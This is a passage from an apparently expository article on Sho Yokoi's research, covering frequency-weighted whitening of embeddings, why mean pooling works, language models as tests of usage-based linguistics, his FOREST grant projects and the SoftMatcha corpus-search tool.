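2. Multiply each centered vector by √p(w), stack the results as the rows of a matrix, and factorise the matrix as UΣVᵀ (a singular value decomposition). V holds the main directions of spread and Σ the amount of spread in each.
3. Multiply each centered vector from step 1 by VΣ⁻¹, which divides it by the spread in each direction.

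The square root appears because computing the spread multiplies each vector by itself, which turns √p(w) into p(w).

Suppose a language has three words with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). The ordinary mean is (0.33, 1) and the frequency-weighted mean is (0.7, 0.4). Subtracting the ordinary mean gives the most common word a length of 1.20 and the rarest a length of 1.05, while subtracting the weighted mean gives them lengths of 0.50 and 1.75. The weighted mean is close to the most common word's vector, so subtracting it removes much of that vector. Weighting by frequency therefore emphasises rare words. This example covers only centering, and whitening would change the lengths again.

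The table shows average scores on seven sets of sentence pairs, again as correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The last row shows an established method that gives common words less weight and removes a direction that sentences share.

| Processing | GloVe | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| Ordinary centering | 50.9 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| Zipfian centering | 61.0 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
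| Ordinary whitening | 58.7 | 62.6 | 55.8 |
| Zipfian whitening | 67.8 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| Frequency weights and common-direction removal | 62.3 | 66.3 | 68.7 |

Frequency weighting clearly improves whitening. Zipfian whitening beats the established method by a large margin for GloVe, but by less than one point for the other two embeddings. Yokoi and colleagues describe it as better across all models and tasks, but their full results include exceptions, such as the 2012 set, where the established method was ahead for all three embeddings. In a Japanese test, Zipfian whitening scored 65.6, compared with 61.0 for the established method and 55.5 for ordinary whitening.

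In a separate test with GloVe on STS-B, about two-thirds of the benefit came from length alone. Ordinary whitening scored 53.2. Combining its directions with the lengths from Zipfian whitening raised the score to 64.8, and full Zipfian whitening reached 70.2. The importance of length also fits the results on pairs of single words, which researchers compare only by angle. Ordinary whitening did slightly better on these, by 82.3 to 80.9 on one dataset and 84.4 to 84.0 on another. Yokoi and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the datasets, but the loss of length information would explain it equally well.

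They also applied frequency weights to the measurement of isotropy. Their score measures how evenly the variance is divided among the main directions, and equals 1 when every direction has an equal share. Across original and processed embeddings, its rank correlation with performance on STS-B was 0.90 with frequency weights and −0.21 without them. Two popular measures, average cosine similarity and IsoScore, had correlations of −0.07 and 0.00. On SICK-R, the weighted score's correlation was lower, at 0.65. Earlier doubts about whether isotropy helps may have come partly from measuring it over a list of mostly rare words.

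### Why averaging works

All these sentence tests except those of the transport distances represent a sentence by the average or sum of its word vectors. Modern text encoders, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search, often average the token vectors that a Transformer produces, a method called mean pooling. Mean pooling keeps the centre of the token vectors but discards how they spread around it, so two quite different texts could end up with nearly the same vector.

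Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens. Yokoi is the last author. For each pair of texts, they computed

SOCM = (1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

SOCM stands for "second-order collapse by mean pooling". Once the two texts' embeddings are scaled so that each average has length 1, d_μ is the distance between the averages and d_Σ is the difference between the patterns of spread. Both run from 0 to 1. Their sum is a quarter of the optimal transport cost (with squared distances) between two normal distributions that have the same averages and spreads as the texts.

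If one text has the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and another has (1, 0) twice, both averages are (1, 0), so d_μ is 0. d_Σ is 0.25 and SOCM is 0.25. If the second text instead had (−1, 0) twice, SOCM would be 0, because the averages would already separate the texts.

Hara and colleagues computed SOCM for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They compared four general models with eight encoders made from them by contrastive fine-tuning, which trains a model to give related texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones.

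| Original model | SOCM before | SOCM after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet 0.100 |
| nomic-bert | 0.139 | nomic-embed 0.122 |

The loss fell in seven of the eight encoders, though only slightly in two. On passages from MS MARCO, a search dataset, it fell in six and rose in all-MiniLM and nomic-embed.

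The encoders with low scores avoid the loss because their token vectors within a text lie close together, leaving little spread to discard. Hara and colleagues proved that such concentration leads to a low SOCM, and compared BERT with GTE-base layer by layer to see where it arises. Attention tended to pull token vectors together in both models. The models seemed to differ in the residual connection, which had less effect on the spread in GTE-base's final layer. Why fine-tuning causes this is still unknown, but possibly it is because fine-tuning rewards only the average, so useful information has to be in the average.

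A low SOCM means that averaging loses little of the information in the token vectors. Those vectors may already lack detail from the text, since a model could also get a low score by making all its token vectors alike.

Models with a lower SOCM tended to score better on MTEB, a benchmark of 41 English tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.68. This is moderate evidence at best, because there were only 12 models and four of them were the original models, which had not been fine-tuned to produce text vectors. The correlation may therefore partly reflect other benefits of fine-tuning.

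Other researchers are less positive about averaging. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) notes that an average cannot contain more information about a text's author than the full set of token vectors. As an example, it says that mean pooling cannot distinguish two passages with the same function words in a different order. That is strictly true only if reordering the words leaves the token vectors unchanged, and in a Transformer it usually changes them. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that pooling inevitably dilutes the meaning of a text with several sentences. This is a greater concern for long documents than for the short texts in the SOCM study.

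### From static vectors to large language models

The theory behind the information-gain result also applies to language models, because their last layer turns a vector into word probabilities with the same kind of formula. Here the vector represents a position in a text, and its information gain is how far the model's prediction at that position differs from its average prediction. Oyama and colleagues tested this on 2,000 sentences. The table shows how much of the variance a straight line explained, with and without the centering and rescaling the theory requires.

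| Model | Original vectors | Centered and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 18% | 0.3% |
| RoBERTa | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-2 | 5% | 43% |
| Llama 2 | 11% | 13% |

Oyama and colleagues conclude that the relationship holds approximately. That seems generous, since most of the figures are low and the theoretically correct adjustment made the fit worse in two of the four models. They also report cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.98 between length and gain, but two sets of positive numbers can easily have a high cosine similarity without a close linear relationship.

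The link between a vector's length and its word's importance can reverse. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi and colleagues explain that the link depends on how a model accounts for word frequency. The skip-gram formula has a separate term for how common a neighbouring word is, so the vectors can represent information gain. Standard language models learn to predict words without such a term, and the word vectors in their output layer tend to be longer for common words.

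Frequency weighting has carried over better to models like BERT, which produces a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Common words therefore already count for more when researchers whiten all the vectors from a body of text. To test whether this matters, Yokoi and colleagues cancelled the effect by scaling down the vectors of frequent words. On the same seven sets of sentence pairs, BERT averaged 60.7 without whitening, 67.6 with ordinary whitening and 55.1 with the frequency effect cancelled. RoBERTa and a similar model, DeBERTa, showed the same pattern.

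These are all small models that produce vectors for comparing texts. The encoders in the mean-pooling study are no larger, with 30 to 137 million parameters, and were tested in English. None of this work shows that changing the geometry of a large language model's vectors would improve the text it writes. Yokoi and colleagues propose building Zipfian whitening into the training of large language models by penalizing uneven vectors, but they have not tested this.

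## What language models can show about language

Yokoi also uses language models to study language itself. In March 2025, at the opening of the NINJAL center, Yokoi argued that these models give researchers a new way to test empiricist accounts of language, which hold that people's command of language grows out of experience. A language model starts with no grammar or dictionary and learns by predicting the next word across hundreds of billions of words of text. Yokoi describes this as trying to capture only "meaning as use". If the model ends up handling nouns and verbs correctly, experience of text was enough to teach it to do so.

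### Objections and Yokoi's reply

Yokoi's slides present objections from other researchers. Emily Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 paper made the phrase "stochastic parrot" famous, hold that a language model imitates human speech without any intention to communicate, any model of the world or any idea of what other people are thinking, and that people credit it with understanding because it is fluent. Citing evidence from cognitive science and neuroscience, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues (2024) argue that using language and thinking are separate abilities, and that models are good at language but bad at thinking.

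Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy depends on how common a problem is. Models could multiply a number by one constant and add another when the constants were the familiar ones for converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but they failed when the constants changed slightly. In a July 2024 talk, Yokoi explained another of their examples, a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding is the same kind of problem for any shift, but models did fairly well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the web, and very badly with 8. They also did better when the decoded text was a natural sentence. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% for likely word sequences and 13% for unlikely ones.

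Yokoi replies that pattern recognition can do more than the critics suppose, such as identifying word categories. The instructions in a joke recipe that circulates in Japan are, roughly, to take some ofchobetted teff, mabgad it and make it into lit. Readers don't know the words, but they can tell from the grammar that teff is probably an ingredient and mabgadding a way of preparing it. Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky (2021) tested language models on the same skill with invented English words such as "blick" and "dax", and Yokoi cites this as something the models do reasonably well.

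Relations between words are another example. Michael Hahn and Navin Goyal (2023) proposed that models learn them from parallel structures, as when a text gives the capital of one country after another. A model that has learned the relation can complete "Japan -> Tokyo, Ghana ->" with "Accra". In the slides, Yokoi describes this as something models may be doing, and notes that the theory assumes the prompt has the same form as the repetitions in the training text and does not cover generalisation.

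The last example is analogy between whole systems, such as understanding an electric circuit as water flowing through pipes, with the battery as the pump. In July 2024 Yokoi asked whether models could do this kind of abstraction. In the March 2025 slides, he suggested that it probably comes next.

Yokoi closes the talk with a stronger claim of his own, that language models have succeeded in abstracting at each level from experience alone. The examples don't fully support this. The evidence for word categories is reasonable, but the case for relations is mostly theoretical, and the case for whole systems is a conjecture in the slides.

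The reply does little to answer Bender and colleagues, since a model could sort words into categories without intending to communicate anything. The frequency effects are less of a problem for Yokoi than they seem. The scores are out of date, because newer models reason far better, but one would expect a system that learns from examples to be sensitive to frequency. In 2024 Yokoi concluded from the frequency effects that models do something quite different from thinking a problem through, and hinted in brackets that people might do the same.

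Mahowald accepts that language models are good at language, so the objection does little to weaken the case for using them in linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) have since made that case directly in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, arguing that the models are working examples of usage-based approaches to language but do not replace linguistic theory.

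### Experiments and mathematics

Yokoi points out that the idea of language arising from experience has a long history in the humanities, and names four versions of it:

- Gottlob Frege's principle that a word has meaning only in the context of a sentence
- Ludwig Wittgenstein's later view that meaning is use
- the usage-based grammar of Joan Bybee and Michael Tomasello, in which people acquire grammatical rules gradually from the language they encounter
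- the cognitive semantics of George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, which bases meaning on bodily experience and cognitive processes

According to Yokoi, language models now let researchers do experiments and mathematics on such ideas. The experiments are possible because a model, unlike a person, can be taken apart. When Damai Dai and colleagues (2022) suppressed the neurons they had linked to a particular fact, the model became worse at predicting words that express that fact, but no worse at predictions about other facts. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues (2024) called the idea that such neurons store knowledge an oversimplification at best, partly because the same editing methods can change how a model handles grammar.

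The mathematics is easier because a model's vectors lie in a continuous space. Older language software worked in stages, splitting a sentence into words, building a tree of its grammar and then working out its meaning. Yokoi says these discrete structures were very hard to model and optimise, whereas vectors can be studied with geometry and linear algebra. His own research, for example, links the length of a word's vector to the word's information gain.

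Some of the four traditions are easier to test this way than others. Usage-based grammar is the best fit, because it makes claims about what people can learn from the language they encounter. Frege's principle is not about learning. Lakoff and Johnson's theory, which ties meaning to bodily experience, is an awkward fit for a model trained only on text. If such a model does well, that is some evidence that a body is not necessary.

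Even for usage-based grammar, a successful model shows only that this kind of learning is possible, not that children learn this way. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, thousands of times fewer than a large model is trained on. The Transformer's design also affects what it learns easily, so it is a slight overstatement to say that it learns from experience alone.

Chatbots receive more training after they learn to predict text, which further complicates the argument. In July 2024 Yokoi set this later training aside as a small correction, because it used little data and could work by making simple changes to the model. According to the March 2025 slides, web text is running out and the field is entering an era of such training. Models that have only learned to predict text are therefore the better test of Yokoi's argument.

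### Later talks

Yokoi has continued to raise the broader question of whether intelligence is pattern matching. In the July 2024 slides, Yokoi asked whether this is true of all intelligence, and in June 2025, more narrowly, whether higher human thought might be mostly pattern matching. Yokoi listed both questions as research interests and did not set out to prove an answer in either talk.

In September 2025 Yokoi gave a keynote to the Japan Association for English Corpus Studies with the same title as the July 2024 talk, which translates as "What a 'stochastic parrot' can do, and why it can do it". According to the abstract in the association's programme (英語コーパス学会, *第51回大会資料*, 2025), he planned to explain language models as far as mathematics and engineering allow, and then discuss what they could and could not teach us about human language and intelligence.

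Yokoi then spoke on "Natural Language as a Geometric Object" at a workshop on machine learning and physics, according to Tohoku NLP Group's *Talk at the Noto-Workshop on Machine Learning and Physics 2025* (2025). Tohoku University lists an invited talk from January 2026 titled "'Non-Logical' Capacities of Language Models". The title would fit the interest in pattern matching but does not indicate a change of view.

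The slides from July 2024, March 2025 and June 2025 take no position on AI risk, safety or regulation, although the 2024 slides list social effects such as copyright problems, threats to jobs and a possible loss of linguistic diversity.

### The FOREST project

Yokoi's grant from JST's FOREST programme runs from October 2024 to March 2028. Its title translates roughly as "Creating a geometry of language that connects meaning, data and models". According to Tohoku University's summary, the main aim is a theory that links concepts to do with meaning, the statistics of text, and the geometry of a model's internal representations. Yokoi hopes to use it to make models easier to interpret, and to develop general techniques for adding or removing a model's abilities and knowledge in a stable way.

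The information-gain result already links all three for single words in a simple model. The project would have to do the same for many more kinds of meaning, such as the difference between names and ordinary words. Yokoi's first annual report, filed from NINJAL, gives the example of "Biden" and "Trump". Their vectors are fairly similar because people use the names in similar ways, yet swapping them can make a true sentence false. The vectors for "vivid" and "bright" are also similar, but one word can often replace the other.

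*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), by Masaki Sakata, Yokoi and others, examines how models distinguish the entities that names refer to, given that people can share a name or have several. The researchers checked whether the vectors a model produces for mentions of the same entity formed a cluster. One score falls when a cluster mixes different entities, and another falls when mentions of a single entity are scattered. Across five models, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The information that distinguished the entities took up only a few dimensions in the early layers.

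The same five researchers followed this with *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), on categories nested within larger ones, such as countries within continents. They conclude that models represent these hierarchies linearly, meaning that multiplying a model's vector by a matrix is enough to recover the information. Linear structure would help with the project's practical aims, since a linear feature is easy to find and to change by adding or subtracting a vector. But a matrix can also recover information that the model never uses, so changing the vector and observing the effect is the more important test.

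A third study compares a model with human readers. Mamba is an alternative to the Transformer that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called the state. Its designers started from equations for a system that changes continuously, so the model has to decide how much time each token takes up. In simplified form, the update is

hₜ = exp(−Δₜ) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ xₜ

where h is the state, x is the new input and Δ is the timestep, which the model computes separately for each token. With a timestep of 0.1, the model keeps about 90% of the old state. With a timestep of 2, it keeps about 14%, and the new token has much more influence.

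*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026), by Yuji Yamamoto, Shinnosuke Isono, Yoshinobu Kawahara and Yokoi, reports that these timesteps correspond to how long people spend reading. The result is appealing because nobody trained Mamba to imitate readers. But people take longer over long and rare words, so any quantity that reflects word length or frequency will be related to reading time. The timesteps would be more interesting if they predicted something about reading that length and frequency don't.

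The annual report lists three other results besides the entity study: the work on changes in word meaning, the method for transferring abilities to smaller models, and a search tool called SoftMatcha. Most of this is hard to credit to the grant, because according to Yokoi's publication list, earlier versions of the entity study, the work on word meaning and SoftMatcha had all appeared before October 2024.

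The aim of adding and removing knowledge has received the least attention so far. A team from Sakana AI and the Institute of Science Tokyo used the transfer method, TAID, to build a small Japanese model, but TAID compares the models' predictions rather than their internal geometry. The closest work is probably the 2026 study of why task arithmetic fails, since that technique is meant to give a model new abilities.

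Other groups are studying the link between text statistics and geometry. In August 2026, Yokoi posted reading-group slides on one such paper, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues.

### Searching text by meaning

Testing whether a model's abilities come from patterns in its training text requires a way to find those patterns. Linguists usually search a corpus with a concordancer, which lists every occurrence of a phrase with the words around it. An ordinary concordancer finds only exact matches, so a search for "the jazz musician" misses "the blues singer". SoftMatcha, which Hiroyuki Deguchi, Yokoi and others published in 2025, also finds phrases whose words have similar vectors. Yokoi explains the method in three steps:

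1. For every word in the corpus, store a list of the positions where it occurs.
2. For each word in the query, add the positions of words with similar vectors to its list.
3. Shift the lists to allow for the order of the words in the query, and keep the positions that appear in all of them.

Suppose "the" occurs at positions 4 and 20, "jazz" or a similar word at 5, 21 and 30, and "musician" or a similar word at 6 and 22. Subtracting 1 from each position in the second list gives 4, 20 and 29, and subtracting 2 from each position in the third gives 4 and 20. Matching phrases start at 4 and 20 because those positions are in all three lists.

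The method can search about a billion words in less than a second because it builds the lists of positions in advance and doesn't read through the corpus during a search. Deguchi and colleagues also tried it on Latin, in which one word can take many forms that an exact search would treat as unrelated.

These three steps match one word at a time, so they cannot find a paraphrase with a different number of words. They also ignore context when they add similar words. A search that includes "bank" may add words related to rivers as well as money.

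SoftMatcha 2, which Masataka Yoneda, Yokoi and others presented at the ICML conference in July 2026, extends this kind of search to corpora of about a trillion words, a thousand times as many as before and enough to cover the training text of many language models. The tool could help with the dispute over frequency, because researchers checking whether a model has seen a problem before need to count near matches as well as exact ones.
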